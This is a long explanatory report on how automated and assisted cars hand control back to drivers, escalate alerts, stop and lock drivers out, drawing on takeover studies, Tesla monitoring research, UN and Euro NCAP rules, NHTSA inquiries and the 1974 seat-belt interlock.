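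Those figures are group averages, which hide the slowest drivers, so four or five seconds may be less generous than it seems. When Eriksson and Stanton measured individual drivers who were under no time pressure, takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those drivers had no need to hurry, so the longest times don't show that they needed that long, but they do show how long a comfortable handover can take when the car gives plenty of notice.

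Most of the data also comes from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real-road takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The people taking over were probably test drivers paid to be ready, and commuters are unlikely to respond as quickly.

The definition of "takeover" also matters. Liang and colleagues measure the time until the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. A startled driver can do either before she understands what is happening.

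The seven-second margin comes largely from a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, who gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice at 120 km/h. Drivers first acted after an average of 2.1 seconds when given five, and 2.9 when given seven. Other studies suggest that drivers generally take over better with more time, so a quick takeover can be a sign of hurry. Gold and colleagues recommended at least seven seconds, but found that drivers given seven were poorly aware of the traffic around them.

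Later recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues compared the recommended periods in ten studies with the time drivers took, and found that drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, with an average of 6 seconds left over. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will take and add a similar buffer. This is attractive for motorway exits, where the car can warn the driver earlier if they are slow or absorbed in a film. It helps much less with sudden events, because the time available depends on the hazard.

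More warning time doesn't always help. In one study older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, but Liang and colleagues conclude that an unnecessarily long warning period makes outcomes worse, because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They describe this as a general pattern and don't say how long the period should be. A car could avoid the problem by giving the reason and a countdown, such as "Motorway ends in 2 km", so that a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong doesn't go back to her film.

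The danger can also continue after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. This is partly because they chose cases where the gap was still closing, and such a gap will usually shrink a little more. The results are still a good reason to keep collision warnings and automatic braking at full strength during a handover, and to add a second or two to any estimate of the time a driver needs.

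In that dataset, drivers began to act before the assistance disengaged in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering.

### The type of hazard and the idle driver

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested whether the hazard or the driver's mental load affects a takeover more. They put 38 licensed drivers, with an average age of 28, in a simulator that drove itself until a recorded voice asked them to take control. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a stopped or crashed vehicle blocking the left lane. Before the request, the driver either had nothing to do, held a conversation, or did a memory task comparing each item with the one two places earlier. Every driver faced all six combinations.

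The time drivers took depended mostly on the hazard. With no extra task, they needed about 15 seconds from their first input to get clear of the pedestrian and under 9 seconds to get clear of the blocked lane. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s². The conversation and the memory task changed the time by less than a second, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

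Azimi and colleagues suggest that cars should classify the hazard and warn earlier, or more urgently, when it is a pedestrian. That seems sensible, although their experiment didn't vary when the warning came. They measured how long drivers took to finish the manoeuvre, not to start it. A driver can change lanes to pass a stationary car but may have to stop for a person standing in the road. The pedestrian also always came before the blocked lane, so drivers may have been better prepared for the second hazard.

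Surprisingly, drivers with nothing to do rated the trials as more mentally demanding than drivers who had done the memory task, and thought they had performed worse. They also had more of the brief rises in skin conductance that accompany arousal, about five per trial compared with two. Azimi and colleagues argue that waiting for a rare emergency is itself a strain, so researchers shouldn't treat idle supervision as a neutral baseline. They suggest that future cars might give drivers some light, structured activity instead of simply forbidding distractions.

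It is too early to build that into a car, because the drivers who had a task did not take over any better. Azimi and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers may also have neglected the task and watched the road. Both tasks left the driver's eyes free, so the findings don't support letting drivers read a phone. They do fit older research on vigilance, and give designers some reason to prefer activities connected with driving, such as light steering.

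### How sure the car should be before it warns

A car can never be certain that it will need the driver, so its designer has to choose how probable a takeover must be before the warning sounds. Let p be the probability that the driver needs to take over, W the cost of a false warning and M the cost of staying silent when she was needed. Warning costs (1 − p)W on average, because the warning is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent costs pM. It is better to warn when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

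p > W / (W + M).

The threshold for warning the driver follows the same reasoning as the one for refusing to engage the automation. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false warning, the car should warn once the probability that the driver needs it reaches 1/201, or about 0.5%. At exactly that threshold, the car gives 200 false warnings for every one the driver needs. Many warnings will come at higher probabilities, but even if the average is 2%, 49 in 50 will be false.

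The formula wrongly assumes that a warning always prevents the harm and that the driver never notices the danger without one. If g is the share of dangers that the driver handles only because of the warning, the threshold becomes W / (W + gM). Suppose an attentive driver would handle 85% of dangers without a warning and 95% with one, so g is 0.1 and the threshold is about 5%. A driver looking at her phone might handle 10% without a warning and 70% with one, so g is 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.8%. The car should therefore warn a distracted driver much sooner than an attentive one, which it can do if it uses both the driver monitoring system and the risk estimate to decide when to warn. These figures are invented, but most drivers would probably need earlier warnings when distracted.

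False warnings also lower g over time, because people stop responding to alarms that are nearly always wrong. A designer who sets the threshold by weighing each warning separately will miss this effect. Suppose a sensitive system warns before 95% of dangers, but its drivers have heard so many false alarms that they respond in time to only 60% of the warnings. They then respond in time to 57% of the dangers. If a less sensitive system warns before 80% of dangers and its drivers respond in time to 90% of the warnings, they respond in time to 72% of the dangers.

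The car can reduce the conflict by showing a small light or short message when a takeover might be needed, and saving the full takeover request for when the need is fairly certain. If the light disturbs the driver a tenth as much as the request, the probability needed to justify it is roughly a tenth as high. The car can also slow down until the hazard is confirmed or ruled out. At 100 km/h instead of 130, it takes 13 seconds to cover the same 361 metres, which gives the sensors more time to distinguish a stopped car from a sign.

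How much a false warning disrupts the driver also depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 she should be watching the road anyway, so a warning to look ahead disrupts her very little. At Level 3 a false takeover request makes her put down her book and drive, even though the car is meant to free her from driving.

### Tesla's drivers and the missing warnings

No general rule requires a Level 2 car to warn its driver that it can't handle the conditions, but NHTSA is investigating whether the lack of such a warning can be a safety defect. In October 2024 the agency began examining crashes of Teslas that were using Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. Tesla's system relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can make them much less effective.

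NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. In additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In June 2024, Tesla began work on an update to its software meant to recognise degraded visibility. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there could have been more than nine.

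In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its Tesla inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. The analysis covers more than 3 million cars (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether the agency should force a recall.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility after the cause comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long passes between the alert and the system switching off. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. The answers would show how many seconds of warning the driver gets, so any designer of a warning system could use the same questions. The letter raises the possibility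 that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system was impaired, or that they were supposed to step in.

A better alert may not give the driver enough time to act. If a car travelling at 110 km/h enters fog and can detect objects only 50 metres ahead, an alert about an object can give the driver at most about 1.6 seconds. The car has to warn the driver about the fog itself and slow down at the same time.

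NHTSA opened its other inquiry, into cars that break traffic laws, as a preliminary evaluation in October 2025 (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). By then the agency had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Most of the reports involved cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Several had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

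The agency wants to know whether drivers had any warning, or enough time to respond without one. Some of the cars had stopped correctly at the red light and then set off again. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² travels about 7 metres in 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. By then it may be in the path of crossing traffic. A driver who is watching the light with a foot near the brake should respond faster.

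A risk estimate can't help much here, since software that mistakes a red light for a green one won't detect the danger. Showing the driver what the car is about to do might help. Some drivers complained that the system gave no notice of its next manoeuvre. A clear signal a second or two before the car moves off, or a rule that the driver must confirm any start from a junction, would give her a chance to object. Confirmation at every junction would be a nuisance, and after a few hundred correct starts she might confirm without looking.

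Outsiders may struggle to judge how often late warnings contribute to crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

### Passengers who can't take over

A takeover request is useless in a car without controls, such as the Cybercab. Warning its passengers that a crash is likely may only frighten them, since they can't prevent it.

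The threshold formula gives the same answer. If a warning prevents one in a hundred of the injuries that would otherwise occur, and an injury is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should warn only when the danger is at least 33% likely. The warning is worth even less in a sudden emergency, because the car can tighten the seat belts faster than a person can understand a sentence. It makes more sense to get the belts fastened before the trip starts and to remind anyone who takes one off.

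With some notice, passengers can still sit back, stow a laptop or hot drink, hold a child's hand and stay seated until the car has stopped. They may also know something the car hasn't detected, such as that a passenger is having a seizure or that there is smoke in the cabin. A button or spoken command that asks the car to stop and connects them to a person lets them act on what they know. The car should choose where to stop, since a panicking passenger may not notice that the car is on a level crossing.

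The car should briefly tell passengers what will happen next, for example, "Heavy fog ahead. The car is slowing and will stop at the next safe place. Stay belted." After the stop, they need to know whether to get out, which door is away from the traffic, and how long help will take. The car should give the message aloud and on a screen so that blind and deaf passengers get it too.

Warnings need more careful wording in a Level 4 car with a steering wheel. A message such as "System limit reached" could lead a passenger who has just woken up, or has been drinking, to grab the wheel. The car should say that it is still driving and that nobody needs to do anything.

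## Alerts, emergency stops and lockouts

A driver may ignore a warning or sleep through it, so the car needs an escalation sequence, a timed series of stronger alerts after which the car slows down or stops by itself. Many cars then impose a lockout, a period in which the driver can't switch the automation on again.

### From a grey icon to a continuous tone

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded the alerts that Tesla's Autopilot gave in Model 3 cars. In 2021 and 2022, Autopilot judged attention only by the force on the steering wheel and did not use the cabin camera. When it detected too little force, it began the following steps:

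| Step | Central screen | Sound | Car | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly and a flashing blue light | None | Keeps driving | Up to about 15 s |
| Second alert | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Keeps driving | 3 s on average, at most about 10 s |
| Third alert | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Keeps driving | Very brief |
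| Final alert | Large red hands and a notice that steering assistance is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out | About 9 s on average, including the third alert |

On average, the steps take about 25 seconds in total, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 760 metres. The car makes no sound for more than half of that time, so a driver reading a message on her lap could easily miss the prompt. The timing varied with the driver's behaviour and the road. In three cases the software went straight from the silent prompt to the continuous tone.

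A car that tracks the driver's eyes can sound an alert much sooner. The 2024 text of UNECE Regulation 171 sets a deadline for each step. The first reminder must come once the driver has looked away for 5 seconds, and it must include sound or vibration unless the car can confirm that she has noticed the visual message. A stronger alert must follow by 8 seconds. By 13 seconds the car must instruct her to steer by hand immediately, and by 18 seconds it must start bringing itself to a stop. At 110 km/h, a car travels 550 metres in 18 seconds.

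The limits for hands are looser. The first reminder, which can be silent, comes after 5 seconds without a hand on the wheel, or after 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Sound or vibration must follow within another 10 seconds, and the car must begin to stop within 10 seconds after that. A driver with her hands off the wheel could therefore travel for 30 seconds before the car begins to stop, if it registers her as watching the road.

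A faster alert sequence helps only if the software starts and continues it at the right times. Under Regulation 171, a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention, the same reset time used by the Ford system in the San Antonio crash. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances, for example by requiring a longer look or issuing the next reminder immediately, but leaves the details to them.

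### Why alerts add senses while the car keeps steering

A visual prompt works only if the driver is looking towards it. Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that drivers are more likely to respond when an alert reaches several senses at once, so most sequences add tones or vibration as they escalate. Starting with the loudest alert would annoy drivers who had only relaxed their grip, and might startle someone into swerving or braking hard.

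Even the mild first alert can draw drivers' eyes away from the road. During Autopilot's silent prompts, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, while the share spent on the central screen rose from 12% to 32%. Over a three-second alert, that adds about 0.6 seconds of screen time. A light near the windscreen or a vibration in the seat could give the same message without drawing drivers' eyes to the middle of the car.

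Most systems keep steering during the final slowdown, because a driver who has ignored every alert may not be holding the wheel, and the car could otherwise drift into the next lane or off the road. Slowing down reduces the force of any collision, and the feel of the car braking may rouse a driver who has ignored the sounds. Some cars also call for help.

American carmakers have not committed to this approach. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 2 Driver Monitoring Principles*, voluntary guidelines from the industry's trade body, gives three examples of what a car might do when the driver ignores the stronger alerts: switch off the Level 2 system, leave a larger gap to the car ahead, or come to a safe stop. Switching off the system would leave a sleeping driver to steer. A larger gap would give more room if the car ahead brakes, but it wouldn't wake the driver. The guidelines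 recommend a first warning within "a reasonable amount of time" but set no specific times.

### What new Tesla drivers learned in a month

Mueller and colleagues studied how people's behaviour changes as they get used to such a sequence. They lent Model 3 cars to 14 drivers, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each driver had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, then used the car as their own for a month. Cameras recorded the driver's face, hands and screen. Over 12,161 miles (19,600 km) with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended at the first, silent level.

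| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if it was off | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Escalated alerts became 64% less frequent, and first-level alerts became almost half a second shorter after the first week. One reading is that drivers learned what the car required and did it sooner. Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating alerts change behaviour, both immediately and over the following weeks.

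Drivers may instead have learned how long they could ignore the car. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time with no hand on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points in the window from ten seconds before a first-level alert to ten seconds after it. The shares of time spent on activities unrelated to driving and spent looking somewhere other than the road or the screen each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about 1.1 seconds sooner after an alert ended.

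Both readings are partly true, but the second explains more of the data. If drivers had simply become more attentive, they should have returned their hands to the wheel faster, yet this took 2.8 seconds in both weeks. The modest rise in first-level alerts also combines two opposite changes. Across the month, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of these alerts. Multiplying the alert rates by the shares in the table gives roughly 50 alerts per 1,000 miles that began with both hands off in week 1, and about 190 in week 4. By the same estimate, alerts to drivers who were touching the wheel fell by about a third.

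The sequence therefore trained people to avoid its unpleasant later stages, which is a different skill from watching the road. Harm may still have fallen, because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. The study can't settle whether harm fell, because it didn't measure crashes or near misses. It also examined behaviour only around alerts. If the drivers averaged 60 mph, those periods made up about an eighth of their time on Autopilot, and the drivers may have behaved differently during the rest.

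Autopilot locked drivers out 16 times, which surprised the researchers, who had expected few or no lockouts. One person accounted for 12 of these, another for two, and two others for one each. In five of the 16 trips the driver then tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases only two seconds after the lockout. People who do this may not have read or understood the message. Mueller and colleagues note that many owners of cars with lockouts misunderstand what a lockout is.

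Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one, and the researchers regard them as an effective deterrent, but the evidence is thin. Twelve of the 16 lockouts came from one driver, and no comparison group drove a car without lockouts. That driver might have learned to respond to the continuous tone without them. In eight of the nine lockouts where the cameras recorded the driver's hands clearly, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the sequence began. Some of these drivers may have thought they were doing what the car asked, while others may have been dozing with a hand on the wheel. Eye recordings would help to tell these cases apart, but 11 of the 16 lockouts lack usable ones, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

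Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation would leave drivers less time to do other things. They also suggest adapting the sequence to the driver's record during the trip, so someone who has already had six reminders in 20 minutes might get a tone immediately instead of 15 seconds of silence. Both ideas still need testing. A faster sequence also makes false alarms more annoying, and with a torque sensor it would have been harsher on people who already had a hand on the wheel.

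A companion study compared driving with assistance to manual driving, which the Tesla study did not. According to the IIHS, researchers lent 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system required hands on the wheel. On motorways, the volunteers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it, however much they used the system.

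Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first group drove before either update, the second after an improvement to the lane centring, and the third after a further improvement to the attention reminders. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted for more than 30% of its time with the system on, a very high level that changed little over the month. After the second group, the researchers enrolled only people who did a lot of motorway driving, so the results are not good evidence that better reminders fail. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team could not attribute the differences to the software. The study does show that drivers can still be distracted often when the system requires them to keep their hands on the wheel.

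### Drivers who set out to defeat the monitor

The drivers in these studies mostly followed their cars' rules, but other drivers deliberately try to get round them. On 10 September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about drivers who appear to be asleep in moving Teslas. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he cited an NBC News report that had identified 43 videos of such drivers, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards in cars where something blocks the camera or the driver tries to interfere with detection.

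The videos do not show how common this is, because some may be staged and drivers who sleep unfilmed are not counted. If a driver in one of them really was asleep for several minutes, the car should have gone through every alert and stopped. Either the software didn't detect the sleep or somebody had prevented it from doing so. In both cases the escalation sequence never starts, so making its final step more severe would not help.

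Designers have to protect the signals that start the sequence of alerts, stops and lockouts. Regulation 171 requires makers to guard against foreseeable misuse and against unauthorised changes to software and hardware. It also requires a further check, such as a test for drowsiness, on a driver who has given no input for a long time. Combining independent signals helps because a driver would have to falsify all of them at once. If a signal stays too constant to come from a living person, the software can also reject it and treat the driver's state as unknown.

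In 2023, after the IIHS and MIT study, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve the way Autopilot keeps drivers attentive, so the timings in the first table may not describe a Tesla sold today. The 17 videos from 2026 suggest that the recall did not end the problem.

### What the rules require when nobody responds

At Level 2 the rules limit how long a car can wait for its driver. If the driver does not respond in time, the car must come to a safe stop, a form of minimum risk manoeuvre that Regulation 171 calls a driver unavailability response. If the car can change lanes on its own initiative or after the driver confirms, it must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway, where this is possible and safe. After prolonged inattention, the system must lock the driver out for the rest of the drive, at the latest once the car has begun a second such stop. A driver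 could therefore sleep until the car began its first stop, wake up, and switch the system on again. Autopilot was stricter because it locked drivers out after the first slowdown.

UN delegates have amended these rules since 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the first set of amendments, which lets some systems skip reminders to keep hands on the wheel. Delegates formally adopted the second set, which permits hands-off driving on motorways, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. As hands-off driving spreads, the time limits for looking away from the road will matter more than those for taking hands off the wheel.

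At Level 3 the sequence starts with the takeover request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the request to include sound or vibration from the start and to become stronger, with vibration, within four seconds. The car's screens must stop showing films or other entertainment at once. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and it must wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault. Ten seconds is a minimum, while the Level 2 limits are maximums, because a Level 2 car with an inattentive driver has no competent supervisor and should act soon. A working Level 3 car is driving safely by itself, so it can give its user time.

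The car also issues a takeover request if the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. The request can come later if the user falls asleep. The car may rely on signs of availability that are up to 30 seconds old, a separate warning can then last 15 seconds, and the takeover request lasts at least another 10. A user might therefore be asleep for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, and at 130 km/h it would travel about two kilometres in that time.

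The manoeuvre ends when the car has stopped or the user has taken over. The car's hazard lights come on at the start and stay on after the stop, and the car can't move off without input from a person. The automation stays locked until someone restarts the car.

Euro NCAP encourages a quicker response at any level of assistance. It counts a driver as unresponsive if she doesn't look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning, or if she keeps her eyes closed for 6 seconds. To earn two of the 25 points for driver monitoring, the car must then start an emergency function within 5 seconds of a distinct warning. This function slows the car to a stop, or to less than 10 km/h, while keeping it in its lane or moving it to a safer one. Since the distraction warning comes after 3 to 4 seconds, the car would begin to slow at most about 12 seconds after the driver looked away, compared with 18 under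 Regulation 171.

| Source | When the car starts to stop | Where it may stop | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, 2021–22 | About 16 s after the first prompt, on average | Not specified | Rest of the drive, after one slowdown |
| Regulation 171, 2024 text (Level 2) | At most 18 s after the eyes leave the road | A slower or emergency lane if the car can change lanes, otherwise its own lane | Rest of the drive, at the latest after a second response |
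| Regulation 157 (Level 3) | At least 10 s after a takeover request | The place with the least risk that it can reach | Until the next start, after every manoeuvre |
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | At most about 12 s after the eyes leave the road | Its own lane, a slower lane, the hard shoulder or an emergency area | Not part of the rating |

China now has its own mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems, GB 47955-2026. A national committee published a draft for consultation in September 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) reports that the industry ministry announced the final version on 2 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, 70% of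 new passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance in 2026.

The standard covers basic systems that stay in a lane, basic systems that can also change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists rules on functions, data recording, makers' safety guarantees, communication with the driver, instructions and user training. The evidence on lockouts is weak. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site summarising press reports on the April draft, describes a temporary lockout after repeated hands-off or eyes-off behaviour. The final rule may differ, so makers should check the standard itself for what triggers a lockout and how long it lasts. A separate Chinese standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode, and covers remote assistance and communication with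 users.

### Stopping in a live lane

Stopping is usually safer than driving on with nobody in charge, but a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. A car that stops in its lane because its driver is asleep could go undetected by a hands-free car, like the stopped cars in the BlueCruise crashes.

Slowing down makes a collision ahead less severe but raises the risk of being hit from behind. A car that drops from 110 km/h to 10 has less than a hundredth of its original kinetic energy, but traffic still travelling at 110 km/h closes on it at 100 km/h. The rate of braking matters too. From 110 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s², the target limit in Regulation 157 for the manoeuvre, stops in about 8 seconds and 117 metres. A driver following two seconds behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, stops with about 15 metres to spare. A driver one second behind would have to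 brake harder to avoid hitting the car.

Some invented figures show when the car should keep going to find a better place to stop. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and that one in 10,000 would hit a car stopped there. If help takes ten minutes, about 167 vehicles arrive in that time and the chance of a crash is about 1.7%. Suppose also that the automation, when unsupervised, makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km. Driving on then carries a risk of about 0.1% per kilometre, which stays below 1.7% for about 17 km, so the car should slow a little, put on its hazard lights and continue to the next exit or emergency area. If the automation makes such an error every 100 km, the car should go no further than about 1.7 km, and in heavy fog it might have to stop almost at once.

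The comparison leaves out the risk of stopping on a hard shoulder and the danger of delay. A long search for the perfect place to stop could kill a driver who has had a heart attack. The car can get help to her sooner by calling the emergency services as soon as it classifies her as unresponsive, even if it is still moving.

Regulation 157 similarly allows more disruption to other traffic when the car is trying to leave a live lane. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not make a vehicle behind it brake harder than 3 m/s². In a minimum risk manoeuvre the limit rises to 3.7 m/s², and a gap of half a second is enough when the car is moving towards slower traffic or the hard shoulder. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop with its wheels on the line.

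These provisions help only cars that can change lanes automatically. A basic lane-keeping system stops in its lane, even with an empty hard shoulder beside it. Automatic lane changes added for convenience also give the car a safer way to stop, which is one of the better arguments for adding them. A Level 4 car can start looking for a place to stop as soon as it detects a problem, without first waiting ten seconds or more for someone to take over.

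### How long a lockout should last

A lockout stops a driver from misusing the system now and may discourage misuse later, because drivers dislike losing the system far more than they dislike reminders. Longer lockouts should deter more. The Tesla drivers made six known attempts to switch Autopilot back on, between 2 and 312 seconds after losing it. A two-minute lockout would have blocked two of those attempts, and a five-minute lockout would have blocked five.

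But a lockout also returns the driver to manual control for the rest of the trip, and some drivers ignore alerts because they are nodding off. In a hypothetical example, cars lock out a million drivers, of whom 800,000 were using phones and 200,000 were sleepy. Returning to manual driving halves a phone user's risk of crashing on the rest of the trip, from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. It triples a sleepy driver's risk, from 10 in 10,000 to 30 in 10,000, because the car no longer keeps her in her lane. The table shows the number of crashes under three policies.

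| Policy | Phone users | Sleepy drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lockout | 320 | 200 | 520 |
| Lockout for everyone | 160 | 600 | 760 |
| Lockout for phone users only | 160 | 200 | 360 |

Locking out every driver causes the most crashes in this example, although it helps four out of five. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which could change the result if lockouts prevent enough misuse on later trips. It also assumes that the car can distinguish a sleepy driver from a distracted one. A camera that measures eyelid closure can often do this, but a steering torque sensor can't.

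Euro NCAP's protocol also awards points to cars that switch on lane centring and adaptive cruise control together when they detect sleep or a microsleep, whereas a lockout makes these systems unavailable. The two approaches are compatible if the car keeps steering as an emergency measure, sounding loud alerts and slowing down as it takes the driver to the nearest safe place to rest. This should not feel like a service for tired people, or drivers may set out on long night drives expecting the car to look after them.

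Lockouts usually last until the car is next started. This rule is simple to explain, but its effect depends on the trip. A driver five minutes from home loses almost nothing, while one at the start of a six-hour trip loses the system for the whole drive unless she stops. Ending the lockout is reasonable if she stops to sleep, but she can also end it within a minute by stopping and restarting the car, while still as tired as before. A car that estimates drowsiness could keep hands-free driving unavailable after a restart until there is enough evidence that she is alert.

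Another option is to postpone the penalty. The car could help a sleepy driver to a rest area, then withhold the automation for the next few trips, when she is probably fit to drive by hand. This avoids taking the automation away while she is unfit to drive, but a delayed penalty is harder for her to connect with the behaviour that caused it. In a shared car, the software would also have to tie the penalty to a driver profile.

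## What drivers will accept

A driver who dislikes an attention check can leave the automation off, fool the sensor, buy a different car or complain to a politician. Each response reduces whatever safety the check provides. Americans tried several of them in 1974, when the government required cars that would not start until the people in front had put on their seat belts.

### The 1974 starter interlock

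From August 1973 NHTSA required a starter interlock in new cars that lacked automatic protection such as air bags. Sensors detected which front seats were occupied, and a circuit blocked the starter motor until each occupant had pulled out or buckled a belt after sitting down. Owners of earlier cars, which had only a light and a buzzer, had silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

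The agency saw the interlock as a stopgap until air bags were ready. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), it had funded only one comparison beforehand, in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with buzzers and 56% in cars with the interlock, not significantly more than with buzzers. About a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the device if it were in their own car.

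The first results on the road looked much better. Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, report nearly 30,000 roadside observations of 1974 cars in 19 American cities. In February 1974, 64% of front-seat occupants wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 3% in 1973 cars. Part of that gap came from a new one-piece belt that joined the shoulder strap to the lap strap. Including people who wore only a lap belt, the figures were 76% and 27%.

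Belt use then fell. By the autumn, 41% of people in 1974 cars wore both straps, and by June 1975, 35% did. Telephone interviews with 2,226 owners and drivers help explain why. A third said somebody had defeated the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% tricked it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs or hooking it to the door handle. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly admitted in a column that she had bypassed the "ridiculous" system in her car.

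Some of these owners had a good reason. Nineteen per cent reported a malfunction, most often a car that would not start even with the belt fastened, and about half of those owners were still driving with the fault. The sensors also registered luggage as passengers. A firm in North Carolina advertised a $4.98 mail-order override to anyone tired of buckling up "a briefcase, a bowling ball, or even a bag of groceries". A congressman forwarded the advertisement to NHTSA, and Schneider (1974) replied in *FMVSS Interpretation* that such sales were reprehensible but that the agency's authority over a car ended with its first sale.

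In the interviews, 59% of drivers had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% a favourable one. Congress received angry letters, and the House voted 339 to 49 to abolish the requirement, according to TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The law that followed in October 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

### A reminder that worked better than the interlock

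Dealers briefly sold 1975 cars with the interlock disconnected but with a light and buzzer that stayed on until the driver sat down and then buckled up. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) compared these cars with others from the same model year.

| System when the owner bought the car | Belt use that owners reported | Belt use that observers recorded | Owners who said the system no longer worked because someone had defeated it |
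|---|---|---|---|
| Starter interlock | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 65% | 20% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 44% | 4% |
| No working system | 24% | 31% | Not applicable |

Belt use was 15 points lower with the interlock than with the milder continuous reminder, probably because owners who disabled the interlock usually lost the light and buzzer too. The 4-to-8-second reminder annoyed almost nobody but achieved little. These are comparisons between different owners, not an experiment, and observers recorded only 137 drivers with the continuous reminder, but the 15-point gap is too large to be chance alone.

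A car that refuses to engage its automation takes away much less than one that refuses to start, so it should provoke less anger. Drivers also gain less by disabling the sensor. An owner who unplugged the seat sensor in 1974 got a car that worked normally, but a driver who covers a cabin camera can find that hands-free driving is unavailable. She has to fool the camera to keep the automation. In June 2026 the car site Carscoops reported that a $10 doll's head was fooling Tesla's monitor, a workaround comparable to the $4.98 override.

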